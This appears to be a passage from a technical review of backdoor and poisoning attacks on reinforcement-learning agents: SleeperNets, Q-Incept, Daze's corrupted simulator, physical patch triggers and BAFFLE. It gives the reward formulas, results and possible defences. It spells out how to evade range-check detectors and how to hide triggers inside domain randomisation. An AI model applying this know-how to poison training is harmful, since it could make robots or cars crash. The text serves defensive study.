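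One attack altered only 0.002% to 0.003% of training steps in four Atari games and reached a 100% attack success rate in all of them. At the same rates of alteration, TrojDRL reached 99% on Pong but only 16% to 35% on the other three. Choosing when to attack also helped after training. In Breakout, showing the trigger in 0.47% of observations cut the agent's score by 85%. The drop in score measures harm more directly than the attack success rate does.

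This method requires the attacker to know the task well. Cui and colleagues suggest that an attacker targeting a self-driving system could collect data by driving their own vehicle in the area where the target drives. The attacker would still have to guess the developer's reward function, because the attack value depends on it.

### Cancelling the value of what comes next

In SleeperNets, Rathbun and colleagues replaced the fixed bonus with one that depends on what happens next. When the agent takes action a in a triggered state and arrives in state s′, the attacker records the reward

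r = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 for the target action and 0 for any other. The second term subtracts the discounted value of the next state. A learner that follows the Bellman equation adds the same amount back when it works out what the action was worth:

r + γV(s′) = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′) + γV(s′) = 1[a = a⁺]

The target action is therefore worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, whatever follows.

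In the junction example from the first section, the car waits three steps for a gap. Suppose the attacker adds the trigger at step 1. Waiting leads to a state worth 8, so the attacker records a reward of 0 − 0.9 × 8 = −7.2, which cancels the future value and makes waiting worth −7.2 + 7.2 = 0. If the car pulls out and hits another vehicle, the episode ends with no future value to cancel, so the attacker records a reward of 1. This overwrites the −100 for the collision, so the learner never receives it.

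The attacker also has to adjust the reward at the step before the trigger. The state at step 1 is normally worth 6.2, but with the trigger it is worth only 1 to a car that takes the target action. Without an adjustment, the value of the starting state would fall from 4.58 to −1 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.1, and the car might learn to avoid waiting altogether. The attacker therefore adds 0.9 × (6.2 − 1) = 4.68 to the reward at step 0, raising it from −1 to 3.68. The starting state is then worth 3.68 + 0.9 × 1 = 4.58, as before.

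Two theorems follow from these corrections:

- A policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it takes the target action there with probability 1. The value of a triggered state equals the probability of the target action, so it cannot exceed 1.
- A policy is optimal in the normal states of the altered task if and only if it is optimal in the original task. The repair at the preceding step leaves the value of every normal state unchanged under every policy.

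An algorithm that solves the altered task perfectly therefore achieves both of the attacker's objectives. Switching to a better learning algorithm does not defend against the attack, because it will find the backdoored policy more reliably.

The proofs assume that the trigger never occurs naturally, that each triggered state corresponds to exactly one normal state, and that the attacker knows the values. In practice the attacker estimates each value by adding up the discounted rewards in the rest of the recorded episode, which is why the attacker waits until the episode has finished. A neural network trained for a limited time also may not reach the optimal policy, so the theorems explain why the attack should work, but experiments are still needed to test whether it does.

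### The Highway Merge results

Rathbun and colleagues tested SleeperNets on six simulated tasks, with agents trained using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used deep RL algorithm. They compared SleeperNets with restricted versions of the two earlier attacks. TrojDRL-W never forces the agent's actions, and BadRL-M uses a hand-made trigger instead of a tuned one.

The table shows the attack success rate, followed by the benign return as a share of a clean agent's return. Each figure is the average of three training runs with different random seeds, and the researchers report the best of the reward settings they tried for each attack.

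| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL-W | BadRL-M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway Merge | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Safety Car (robot car driving to a goal) | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
| Car Racing | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Bitcoin trading | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
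| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |

In Highway Merge, the agent drives on a motorway and should move left to make room for a joining vehicle. The target action is "merge right", which can cause a collision if done at the wrong moment. The agent sees small greyscale images, and the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel checkerboard at the top of each image.

Some of these differences are uncertain because there were only three runs. TrojDRL-W's success on Highway Merge had a standard deviation of 29 percentage points, and the returns on Safety Car varied by 25 points or more. BadRL-M's 0.2% is also a poor guide to what BadRL can do, because this version lacks the tuned trigger. Rathbun and colleagues add that BadRL poisons only the most dangerous states. Highway Merge has few of these, so the attack altered little.

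SleeperNets reached 95% success on Highway Merge when 0.25% of training steps were altered, but only 1% success when 0.1% were altered. A defence that removed most of the altered records would therefore probably have stopped the attack on this task. TrojDRL-W needed 2.5% of steps altered to reach 92% success, and the agent lost 11% of its normal return. (One appendix table swaps the labels of TrojDRL-W and BadRL-M, but the main text shows the correct ones.) Under SleeperNets, the agent's return fell to 77% of normal when the attacker altered 5% of steps.

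Results in the appendix also cast some doubt on how much the cancellation contributed to the driving result. SleeperNets reached 100% success on Highway Merge without the cancelling term −γV(s′), using fixed rewards of the same size as TrojDRL-W's. This version still edited finished episodes and repaired the preceding reward. When the false rewards were a quarter of that size, the cancelling term raised success from 84% to 99%. Rathbun and colleagues attribute the advantage over TrojDRL-W to the attacker's view of the whole episode.

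Another possible reason is that an attacker who edits finished episodes never shows the trigger to the agent while it is driving. With TrojDRL-W, an agent that has begun to learn the backdoor actually merges right during training and sometimes crashes, which lowers its return.

### Clipping and range checks

The false rewards in the Highway Merge experiment had a magnitude of 40, whereas a whole episode earned about 15 in later experiments on the same task. A developer who looked at the rewards would notice such large values. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of SleeperNets, which does not cap the size of its false rewards.

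A year later, Rathbun and colleagues turned this observation into a simple detector:

flag reward r if r < R_min or r > R_max

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards that the genuine reward function can give. The rule produces no false alarms, because genuine rewards always fall within this range. Many RL implementations also clip rewards to keep training stable, replacing any value outside a set interval with the nearest value inside it. Clipping also reduces oversized false rewards to the interval's upper limit.

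An example shows why this defeats both TrojDRL and SleeperNets. All rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the starting state, one action leads to a state called "Prosper", where the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. The discounted return for this action is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9. The target action ends the episode and gives a reward of 0.

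Suppose the trigger is present at the start. If the attacker must keep rewards between 0 and 1, it can raise the reward for the target action to at most 1 and lower the immediate reward for the other action to no less than 0. The agent still gets a total return of 9 by ignoring the trigger, compared with 1 for taking the target action.

Without clipping, TrojDRL would succeed with any c above 4.5, because ignoring the trigger would then return −c + 9, which is less than the c for obeying it. SleeperNets would record −0.9 × 10 = −9 for ignoring the trigger, since Prosper is worth 10. Clipping turns this −9 into 0, and the attack fails. At γ = 0.99, the later rewards from ignoring the trigger are worth 99 instead of 9, so the attacker needs rewards about 11 times as large.

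A strong TrojDRL attacker can't make a failing attack succeed by forcing the agent to take the target action during training. Forcing makes the agent try the action more often, but the agent then learns that the action has a value of 1.

Experiments support this analysis. In Q*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, rewards in the unrestricted attacks ranged from −5 to +6. On Highway Merge, SleeperNets' success rate fell from 100% to 1.5% when its rewards had to stay within the genuine range, even though the attacker altered 10% of training steps instead of 0.5%.

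Some earlier attacks took some account of the natural limits on rewards, although Rathbun and colleagues write that earlier attacks ignored them. The original *TrojDRL* experiments normalised rewards to lie between −1 and 1, so false rewards of ±1 stayed within that range. Cui and colleagues set their false reward to the smallest positive reward in each game. A check that rewards lie between −1 and 1 would miss both attacks, but a check against the game's own rewards would flag a −1 in a game that never deducts points.

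A larger problem for cars is that the check misses any false reward within the normal range, and the heavy collision penalty that makes the car careful also widens that range. Rewards at the junction run from −100 for a collision to +10 for crossing, so an attacker can record −100 for waiting without leaving the range. With the trigger present at step 1, waiting is then worth −100 + 0.9 × 8 = −92.8 and going is worth up to 10. A fixed false reward is therefore enough for the attack, and the detector does not flag it.

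A better check would compare each reward with the situation that produced it. The developer can run a trusted copy of the reward code on the recorded states and see whether a −100 corresponds to an actual collision. This helps only if the attacker cannot access the records or the reward code, so the check has to run on a different machine.

### Crediting the target action with someone else's success

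Q-Incept, an attack that Rathbun and colleagues designed to pass the range check, also changes the recorded actions. At the junction, it changed "wait" to "go" in the record of a safe crossing.

In the idealised version, the environment secretly carries out the best available action whenever the agent chooses the target action in a triggered state. The target action then leads to the same future rewards as the best action, so the attacker no longer has to compensate for lost future reward and simply adds whatever bonus fits within the range. In the Prosper example, the target action is now worth 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 9 for ignoring the trigger.

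Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems like those for SleeperNets. The first is that the target action is optimal in every triggered state. The second is that a policy is optimal in the normal states of the altered task exactly when it is optimal in the original task. However, the proof of the first theorem leaves out the cap on the bonus. With the cap, the target action can tie with the best action when the genuine rewards at the current and previous steps are already at the maximum.

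A real attacker doesn't control the simulator, so Q-Incept edits the episode after it has finished. The attacker looks for steps where the agent's action turned out much better than its usual behaviour, adds the trigger and changes the recorded action to the target action. The attacker also adds the trigger to steps that turned out much worse, but leaves the bad action in place so that the agent associates ignoring the trigger with a bad outcome. To tell good steps from bad ones, the attacker trains a separate value network alongside the victim's agent.

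The rewards recorded at these steps always equal the highest or lowest reward the attacker has seen so far. They pass the range check because the genuine task has already produced the same values. In Q*bert, Rathbun and colleagues found the altered rewards indistinguishable from natural ones.

They compared the three attacks on seven simulated tasks, limiting each attack to rewards within the natural range. The agents again learned with PPO, and each result is the average of five training runs.

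| Task | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (defending a computer network) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |

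The two older attacks still worked in Breakout. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that single actions matter little there, since the player can often stand still for several steps without losing anything. In Frogger, one wrong move can end the game, so the agent has much more to lose by obeying the trigger. A dangerous target action in a car is like a wrong move in Frogger, so it is harder to plant through rewards alone.

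The clearest evidence that Q-Incept depends on changing the recorded actions comes from the CAGE-2 task. When the attack left those actions unchanged but was otherwise intact, its success rate stayed below 5%. By the end of training on CAGE-2, the full attack changed the action in about 87% of the steps it altered, compared with roughly half in most other tasks.

Highway Merge was the hardest task for Q-Incept. The 61.6% had a standard deviation of 23 points, so some training runs produced a much weaker backdoor than others. The agent's average return was 14.85, about 2% below the returns under the two attacks that failed. Rathbun and colleagues give three likely reasons for the difficulty:

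- Rewards in this task are always positive, so the attacker can't punish the agent for ignoring the trigger.
- The agent learns the task quickly, which leaves the attacker little time to train the value network.
- A crash ends the episode at once, and the agent loses everything it would have earned afterwards.

To test the second reason, they gave the attacker a value network that had already learned the task, and the attacker's success rate rose to 93.4%. An attacker who can practise on the same task beforehand is therefore considerably more dangerous, and in driving research this practice may only require downloading a public simulator.

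The first reason suggests a defence that Rathbun and colleagues raise only as a possibility, which is to design rewards that limit what an attacker can do. For a car, this defence conflicts with the usual reason for a large collision penalty, and the junction car with a penalty of −40 shows what can go wrong when the penalty is too small.

Percentages can make the amount of tampering look smaller or larger than it is. Training on Highway Merge lasted 100,000 steps, so 10% means 10,000 altered records. Training on Safety Car lasted 3 million steps, and Q-Incept also reached 100% success there at a rate of 0.05%, or about 1,500 records. A random sample of a few hundred records would probably contain no altered ones for Safety Car, but dozens for Highway Merge.

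Q-Incept also worked against agents that keep old experience in a replay buffer, with 93% success in Q*bert when the attacker altered 0.5% of steps. For these agents, the researchers adjusted the attack to alter records as the learner drew them from the buffer, because a record that looked unusually good early in training may look ordinary once the agent has improved.

The changed actions leave a contradiction in the data. The record may show "merge right" while the next observation shows the car one lane further left. A developer could compare the stored actions with a separate log of what the simulator carried out, or use a model of the car's motion to check whether each action could have led to the next state. Rathbun and colleagues tested neither check. Both should be easier for a car than for an Atari game, because steering and acceleration have predictable effects, but a false action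 that differs only slightly from the real one could still go undetected. Another defence is to search the finished policy for a backdoor.

### How realistic is access to the training machine?

All of these results depend on an attacker who already has access to the training machine and can edit the data there. Vyas and colleagues call that access "unrealistic".

Their objection is strongest when the attacker has full control of the machine, because such an attacker could replace the finished policy directly and would have little reason to craft false rewards carefully. Poisoned experience makes more sense for someone who controls only part of the system. Large training runs often collect experience on some machines and update the policy on others, so someone who broke into a collecting machine could change observations, actions and rewards but not the policy's weights.

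Poisoned experience is also easier to conceal than weights swapped after training. The developer can detect a swap by comparing the deployed file with the one that training produced. This check does not detect poisoned experience, because the developer's own algorithm produced the backdoored weights and the two files match.

Rathbun and colleagues describe Q-Incept's attacker as much more realistic than earlier ones because it respects the limits on rewards. This makes the attack harder to detect, but no easier to carry out. SleeperNets needs to change only observations and rewards, while Q-Incept must also change actions and train its own value network, which takes computing power. On the researchers' desktop, training in Q*bert ran at 730 steps per second under Q-Incept and 1,038 under SleeperNets. A developer who knew how fast training should run might notice a slowdown of 30%, although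 the researchers think an attacker could reduce it by running the two networks in parallel.

The driving results come from simple simulations. In Highway Merge, which Rathbun and colleagues describe as "simplified self driving", the agent chooses from a short list of manoeuvres. The task includes nothing like the separate perception, planning and emergency braking systems that a real car may have. Safety Car is a small simulated robot, and the researchers replaced its continuous controls with a fixed list of actions.

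The triggers in the Q-Incept experiments are also artificial. The one for Safety Car was an extra yes-or-no value attached to the observation, which has no counterpart on a road. The checkerboard in Highway Merge occupies fixed pixels in the image, so an attacker would have to alter the camera feed to reproduce it exactly, or find a physical object that looks the same to the policy from every distance and angle. Rathbun and colleagues chose such triggers on purpose, so that the trigger's design would not affect their comparison of poisoning methods. Their experiments show that false records can plant a dangerous action in a simulated driving policy, but not whether anyone could trigger that action in traffic.

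The researchers' main practical advice to developers is to isolate training systems so that outsiders can't reach the data. Isolation would block all four attacks described here, but it would not stop attacks that need no access to rewards and enter the system inside a simulator the developer installed.

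## Backdoors planted by a corrupted simulator

Rathbun and colleagues presented Daze at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Daze is a backdoor attack that works entirely from inside a simulator the developer has installed, without reading or altering any reward.

### Why the simulator never sees the reward

Training a robot by trial and error takes many attempts. The two robot policies in the Daze experiments each learned from 2 million steps of simulated experience. At ten steps a second, a physical robot would need more than two days of non-stop operation to complete that many steps, and someone would have to reset it after each crash, which a simulator does automatically.

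MuJoCo and PyBullet are general-purpose simulators, so users define the reward in their code. One user might train a simulated arm to stack boxes, while another trains the same arm to pass instruments to a surgeon. The author of a corrupted simulator can therefore guess what kind of robot a developer is training, but not what behavior the developer rewards.

TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept all depend on reading or rewriting rewards, so none of them works for an attacker who controls only the simulator. Such an attacker needs a penalty that lowers the agent's return in almost any task.

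### Losing control as a penalty

Random commands act as a penalty whatever reward the developer has chosen, because a car that presses its pedals at random crashes and a walking robot that moves its joints at random falls over.

Daze simulates the task correctly most of the time, but occasionally adds the trigger to the observation it returns. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator doesn't carry it out. It returns the same situation without the trigger, and the agent carries on with the task. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its commands with random ones for a while. Rathbun and colleagues call such an agent "dazed". The loss of control lasts longer the further the agent's response was from the target action, so an agent that sets steering angles or motor speeds can learn which way to adjust them.

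The simulator adds a distinct mark, such as noise, to observations from dazed steps. Without this mark, the agent would encounter ordinary-looking junctions where the brakes sometimes do nothing, and its normal driving would get worse.

In the junction car example, let the target action be "go" and let the trigger appear at step 1, where the car should wait and the state is worth 6.2. If the car responds with "go", it gets the same junction back and has lost one step, which is worth −1 + 0.9 × 6.2 = 4.58. If it responds with "wait", the simulator picks at random between waiting and going. Going before the gap opens is worth −1 and waiting is worth 6.2, which averages 2.6. If the simulator picks at random for two steps, the average falls to 0.58, so "go" is the better response in both cases.

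The car learns this without experiencing the consequences of pulling out. When the trigger is visible, the simulator never carries out the "go" action, although a real car would.

The developer's code computes every reward in this process correctly. When a dazed car crashes, the code records −100 for a collision that did happen in the simulation. The rewards therefore pass the range check that stops SleeperNets, and they match the output of a trusted copy of the reward code run on the recorded states.

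### The assumption behind the two theorems

The proof that Daze works rests on random action being a bad idea. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if it satisfies this condition in every state:

V(s) > average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

Q(s, a) here is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the policy. A reasonable policy therefore always does better than it would if the agent took one random action first. The assumption is that for any policy that does not, some reasonable policy does better from every state.

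Two theorems follow:

- A policy can be optimal in the altered task only if it takes the target action in every triggered state. Any other response leads to random actions, which by assumption cost something. With continuous actions, the policy only has to come within a set tolerance of the target.
- A policy that is optimal in the altered task is also optimal in the original one. An agent that always obeys the trigger never becomes dazed, so the best way to behave the rest of the time is the same as before.

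Read literally, the assumption is quite strict, although Rathbun and colleagues describe it as "fairly weak". Even the junction task violates it, because a policy that chooses at random at step 0 and drives perfectly afterwards earns the maximum of 10 at step 3, so no other policy can earn more from there. The attack can still work in such tasks. Rathbun and colleagues argue that it needs only some chance of the agent reaching a state where acting at random does harm.

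The proofs also describe an idealised simulator, which responds to the target action by carrying out whatever the agent would have done without the trigger, so the agent loses nothing by obeying. In the working version, the agent loses a step, which can make obeying the worse choice. If the gap at the junction is already open and stays open, obeying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, while one random choice between going and waiting averages 9, so the car would do slightly better by ignoring the trigger. Experiments are therefore needed to establish how reliably the attack works in practice.

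### Results in simulation

Rathbun and colleagues trained agents with PPO on three standard control tasks and two robot tasks of their own. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps. All the figures below, including those for the robot tasks, come from simulation and are averages over five training runs.

| Task | Attack success | Return with backdoor | Return of clean agent | Steps spent dazed |
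| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 | 2.0% |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 | 0.3% |
| Reacher (arm reaching for a point) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 | 0.19% |
| Intersection (wheeled robot) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 | 2.3% |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 | 1.7% |

In the first three tasks, the target action sets every motor command to −1, which makes the robot fall over or stop moving. An action counts as a success if every command is within 0.2 of the target. The trigger is an extra number attached to the state that corresponds to nothing in a room or on a road. These three results show that the robot acquires the backdoor through ordinary learning, but not that an attacker could present the trigger to a physical robot.

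Rathbun and colleagues report no drop in benign return for the agents in these three tasks, but the mean was about 6% lower than a clean agent's on Half Cheetah and 11% lower on Waiter. Five runs are too few to establish either difference. The paper reports Hopper twice under the same attack settings, with mean returns of 2,321.5 and 1,926.3, a larger gap than either drop.

A small drop in the backdoored agent's return would probably go unnoticed, because a developer who has only the corrupted simulator has never seen a clean agent's return for comparison.

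The 1% rate also understates how much the attacker alters, because it leaves out the dazed steps. Including them raises the poisoning rate to 3.3% on Intersection and 3.0% on Half Cheetah. On Intersection, about 20,000 of the 2 million training steps contained the trigger and another 46,000 ran under random control. Dazed steps generally become rarer as the agent learns to obey, so a developer looking for them should start with early training.

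The attack still worked with fewer triggers. On Hopper, it reached 86.9% success with the trigger in 0.25% of steps, and 95.2% when the loss of control lasted longer.

Changing the learning algorithm did not help much either. With TD3, which reuses old experience and estimates each state's value from its estimates for later states, the attack's success rate on the three control tasks rose to between 99.5% and 100%. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that TD3 learns directly that dazed states have low value, whereas PPO has to estimate this from noisier totals. With DQN, the attack's success rate was about 95% or more in the Atari game Q*bert, but only 74% in Breakout until the attacker raised the trigger rate from 0.3% to 1%.

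Daze beat TrojDRL and SleeperNets by a wide margin on the three control tasks, even though those two attacks could rewrite rewards. The comparison is weaker than it looks because they were designed for short lists of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous commands. On Atari games, which use short lists of actions, SleeperNets reached 100% success and Daze 97.6% to 99.9%.

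### From the simulator to two laboratory robots

The Intersection and Waiter tasks have physical counterparts. In Intersection, a Turtlebot2, a small wheeled research robot, has to wait for another Turtlebot to cross before it can go. The other robot stops for a random time, then goes straight on or turns. In Waiter, a Fetch research robot carries a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both policies receive only low-resolution images from a depth camera, which records distance instead of colour.

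The trigger is a plus-shaped object, which the researchers cut out of foam and hung from the ceiling. During training, the simulator varied its position and size so that the policy would recognise it from more than one viewpoint. The target action is to accelerate forwards for the Turtlebot, and to drive ahead while turning sharply left for the Fetch.

Both policies worked normally on the physical robots when the foam was absent. With the foam in view, one Turtlebot began to stop for the other robot, then drove on and hit it. The Fetch spun to the left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball. The evidence from the physical robots consists of videos and speed plots, with no count of how often the trigger worked. The success rates of 92.3% and 93.2% apply only to the simulated versions.

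The experimental conditions also favoured the attack. Rathbun and colleagues closely matched the sizes of the physical and simulated rooms, and surrounded both with flat walls so that nothing in the background could interfere. They also designed the attack and the task together, whereas the attacker they imagine releases a simulator without knowing what anyone will use it for.

That attacker does not need the rewards but still has to know what the commands mean. In both robot tasks, the target action is the pair of numbers (1, 1). For the Turtlebot, these are the speeds of the left and right wheels, so it drives straight ahead. For the Fetch, they are forward speed and turning speed, so it swerves. An attacker who guesses the command format wrong could plant a backdoor that reliably triggers a harmless action. The guess is much easier in a simulator made specifically for cars, where one command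 is presumably the accelerator.

### A printed patch on the floor

In *Diffusion-Guided Backdoor Attacks in Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) did measure how often a trigger works on a physical robot. They trained policies in simulation and ran them on a TurtleBot3, another small wheeled robot, which had to drive round obstacles to a goal. The trigger was a printed patch on the floor in front of an obstacle. Depending on the attack, the patch was meant to make the robot turn left, turn right, drive straight on or stop.

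The policy gets a partial view of the room from a small camera image and 36 laser scanner distance readings. The patch alters the image but not the laser readings, which still show the obstacle. A fixed pattern also looks different as the viewing angle and lighting change. Huang and colleagues therefore used an image-generating network to produce many versions of the patch during training, then distorted them to imitate changes in distance, lighting and wear. They inserted patches only at steps that had a large effect on learning.

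These are the results on the physical robot for PPO policies, with 5% of training steps poisoned.

| Attack | Reached the goal, no patch | Target behaviour, patch present |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.1% | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 89.1% | 83.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |

With TRPO, a related learning algorithm, the new attack worked 76.3% of the time. Its success rate on PPO policies fell to 43.4% when the researchers trained with one fixed patch, and to 51.6% when they chose the poisoned steps at random. Poisoning 15% of steps raised the rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal only 81.6% of the time when the patch was absent.

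Huang and colleagues attribute the older attacks' poor results partly to the robot's control software, which limits speed, smooths commands and steers away from collisions. They kept that software on in every physical test, so its effect cannot be separated from the difficulty of recognising a printed patch. They don't report the number of trials, so the uncertainty in these percentages is unknown.

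The attack needs more access than a corrupted simulator provides. The paper describes an attacker who can only alter a small share of the training data, but its method also changes the learning rule, pushing the policy directly towards the target action whenever the patch appears. That requires control of the training code. The experiment is good evidence that a printed trigger can work on a physical robot, but it doesn't show that a simulator's author could have planted the backdoor.

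Both groups present their work as new. Rathbun and colleagues say their RL backdoor is, to the best of their knowledge, the first to cause harmful behaviour in real robots. Huang and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe earlier RL backdoor attacks as tested only in simulation, and they cite SleeperNets but not Daze. The two groups may have been unaware of each other's work. Who came first matters less than the kind of evidence, and only the TurtleBot3 study reports a success rate on a physical robot. Neither study involved a deployed product.

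### Why deliberate variation hides the attack

A policy trained in an unvarying simulation often fails on a real robot, because real cameras, floors and motors never exactly match the simulated ones. Developers therefore vary the simulated world during training, a technique called domain randomisation. They may change textures and lighting, add noise to the images and disturb the agent's commands, so that the policy learns to cope with differences it will meet in the real world.

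A legitimate simulator may contain code that puts strange marks on images and code that replaces commands with random ones, and the Daze attack needs both. Rathbun and colleagues noticed that bright objects made their physical depth camera return zeros for whole sections of the image. A simulator could offer a "faulty sensor" setting that imitates this defect, and a trigger would not stand out among its effects. Also, nobody can watch every simulated robot when hundreds train at once.

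One difference between ordinary noise and Daze is that noise occurs regardless of what the agent has just done, while Daze takes control away only after a particular mark has appeared and the agent has failed to take a particular action. Rathbun and colleagues say that defenders need new methods to find this link between the mark, the agent's action and the loss of control without raising too many false alarms. They did not test any defence against Daze. Many existing methods look for backdoors by comparing suspect experience with clean experience, which a developer with a corrupted simulator does not have.

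### Reading the code and comparing simulators

As an immediate precaution, Rathbun and colleagues recommend using open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the developer can read, though they add that reading the code is "not infallible". A reviewer who knows about Daze can look for any place where the agent's choice of command determines whether the simulator carries it out. Finding such a place in a large program with many randomisation options could still take a long time, and the review offers no protection if the developer then runs a different version of the simulator.

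Some simulators are world models, which are neural networks that learn from recorded data to predict what happens next. An agent can train on these predictions. Any corruption would lie in the network's weights rather than in readable code. *TrojanWorld* (2026) studies backdoors in agents that use world models.

A company that writes its own simulator doesn't have to trust an unknown author, but it still has to trust its own staff and any third-party physics engine it uses. Writing the simulator in-house also doesn't help if it runs on an untrustworthy cloud provider's machines. Few small robotics companies could afford to write one from scratch.

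Developers could also check the simulator against a second one written by different people. They would take a state and a command from the training log, give both to the second simulator, and compare its next state with the first simulator's. It is best to compare one step at a time, because small differences between uncorrupted simulators add up over a long run. Running the finished policy in the second simulator is not enough, because the trigger never appears there and the policy drives normally.

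Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s receives a command to brake at 6 m/s². A tenth of a second later, it should be moving at 9.4 m/s. If the first simulator secretly accelerated it at 3 m/s², the log shows 10.3 m/s. Two uncorrupted simulators might model tyres or brakes slightly differently, but both would show the car slowing down. The comparison can also catch an agent that obeyed the trigger, because the log then shows a command to accelerate, after which the car did not move forward at all.

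Domain randomisation weakens this check if it happens inside the suspect simulator, because the developer then expects some commands to be altered. It is better for the developer to randomise in their own code, record every disturbance and require the simulator to execute exactly the commands it receives. Any mismatch then needs an explanation. The records have to come from the actual training run, since a simulator could execute commands correctly in a short test and still alter them during training. As far as the two robot studies show, nobody has yet published a trial of this check against Daze, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

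A developer could also train one policy in each of three independent simulators and have the policies vote. If one simulator plants a backdoor in its policy, the other two policies can outvote it. This addresses a weakness of the voting methods described earlier, which fail when all the data come from one false source. However, it roughly triples the cost of training, and it fails if all three simulators use the same corrupted physics engine.

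Many developers finish by training the policy a little more on the real robot, without the simulator. Whether this would remove a Daze backdoor is untested, but a study of imitation learning suggests it might not. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two commercial industrial arms by altering five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set. An ordinary workshop object in view of the camera then made the arms drop an item in 8 to 10 out of 10 trials, depending on the arm and the task. After further training on clean demonstrations, the backdoor still worked in 3 or 4 out of 5 trials. Five trials is a very small sample, and those arms learned by copying, without rewards. But the backdoor probably survived because clean demonstrations never contain the trigger, so the policy has no occasion to unlearn its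 response. The same would apply to a policy from a corrupted simulator that is trained further on clean experience.

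## Corrupted datasets, borrowed policies and altered software

The backdoor in the two industrial arms came from recorded demonstrations, so the attacker did not need access to the machine that trained the policy. Developers also download ready-made policies and training software from strangers. In each case, the developers themselves bring an outsider's work into training, as they do when they use a simulator that contains Daze, so measures that only keep intruders out do not stop these attacks.

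### False records in a driving dataset

*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who publishes or maintains a dataset for offline RL can plant a backdoor without knowing which algorithm a developer will use. The attacker wants the dataset to include records in which a harmful action taken while the trigger is visible appears to earn a high reward.

Harmful actions are hard for an attacker to find. A dataset recorded by a competent driver contains few of them, and a low reward isn't a reliable sign of one. Lowering the reward for good actions when the trigger is visible only makes the agent less likely to take them, not more likely to take a particular bad action.

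Gong and colleagues therefore train a second policy on the same dataset to earn as little reward as possible. In a lane-keeping task, it should learn to leave the lane quickly. This works better with recorded data than with live trials, because a robot that tries to fail in live trials falls over at once and never learns how to fail from other situations, while a dataset already covers many of them.

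The attacker then picks records at random. In each one, the attacker adds the trigger to the observation, replaces the original action with the reversed policy's action, and sets the reward higher than 75% of the rewards in the dataset. For example, a record of a car braking at an occupied crossing becomes a record in which the trigger is present, the car continues and the reward is high. A range check misses the false reward because it is within the normal range. The file also stays the same size, because the false records replace genuine ones.

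Gong and colleagues ran experiments on three simulated robots and on lane keeping in CARLA, an urban driving simulator. They altered 10% of the records and trained agents with nine algorithms. The driving trigger was a white patch in the corner of the camera image that covered less than 1% of the image. For the robots, the trigger was three velocity readings, each at its median value in the dataset. The table shows average losses on a scale where the deliberately bad policy scores zero.

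| Task | Loss from poisoning, no trigger | Loss with 20 trigger steps in a row | Loss with about 20 trigger steps spread out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 28.3% |
| Half Cheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 12.9% |
| Walker2D (two-legged robot) | 3.0% | 64.7% | 14.9% |
| Lane keeping | 0.7% | 47.4% | 20.1% |

Twenty steps are 2% of a robot episode and about 10% of a driving episode. A trigger did more damage when it stayed in view, as an object beside a road would. The trigger itself caused little of the loss. In a test with the trigger on every twentieth step, cleanly trained agents lost 3.3% on average and poisoned agents lost 27.4%.

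The driving figure is less informative than it looks, because five of the nine algorithms barely learned to drive from this dataset. Without the trigger, their agents had returns between −34 and 49, while the best clean agent had a return of 440. The trigger cut the returns of the three poisoned agents that drove well from 400, 419 and 420 to 207, 216 and 379, a loss of about half for two of them and a tenth for the third. Gong and colleagues don't report how often the cars crashed.

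BAFFLE also needs a lot of false data. A tenth of the driving dataset is 10,000 records, far more than the certificates for offline RL cover. Like Q-Incept, BAFFLE leaves records in which the action doesn't match the next observation.

Logs of human driving often contain no rewards, only what the driver saw and did. *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack designed for such data. The attacker trains a network on a small set of expert recordings to tell good actions from worse ones, then uses the network's scores to estimate how much each step contributes to the whole episode, and replaces the actions that contribute most.

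In Walker2D, this attack cut one algorithm's score from 109.9 to 25.7, compared with 62.4 when the attacker chose steps at random. Careful selection mattered less in one Half Cheetah test, where random choice reduced the score to 24.8 and the new method reduced it to 23.2. All the tests used simulated robots, although He and colleagues give self-driving as their motivation. The attack has no trigger, so a developer who tests the policy will see that it performs badly.

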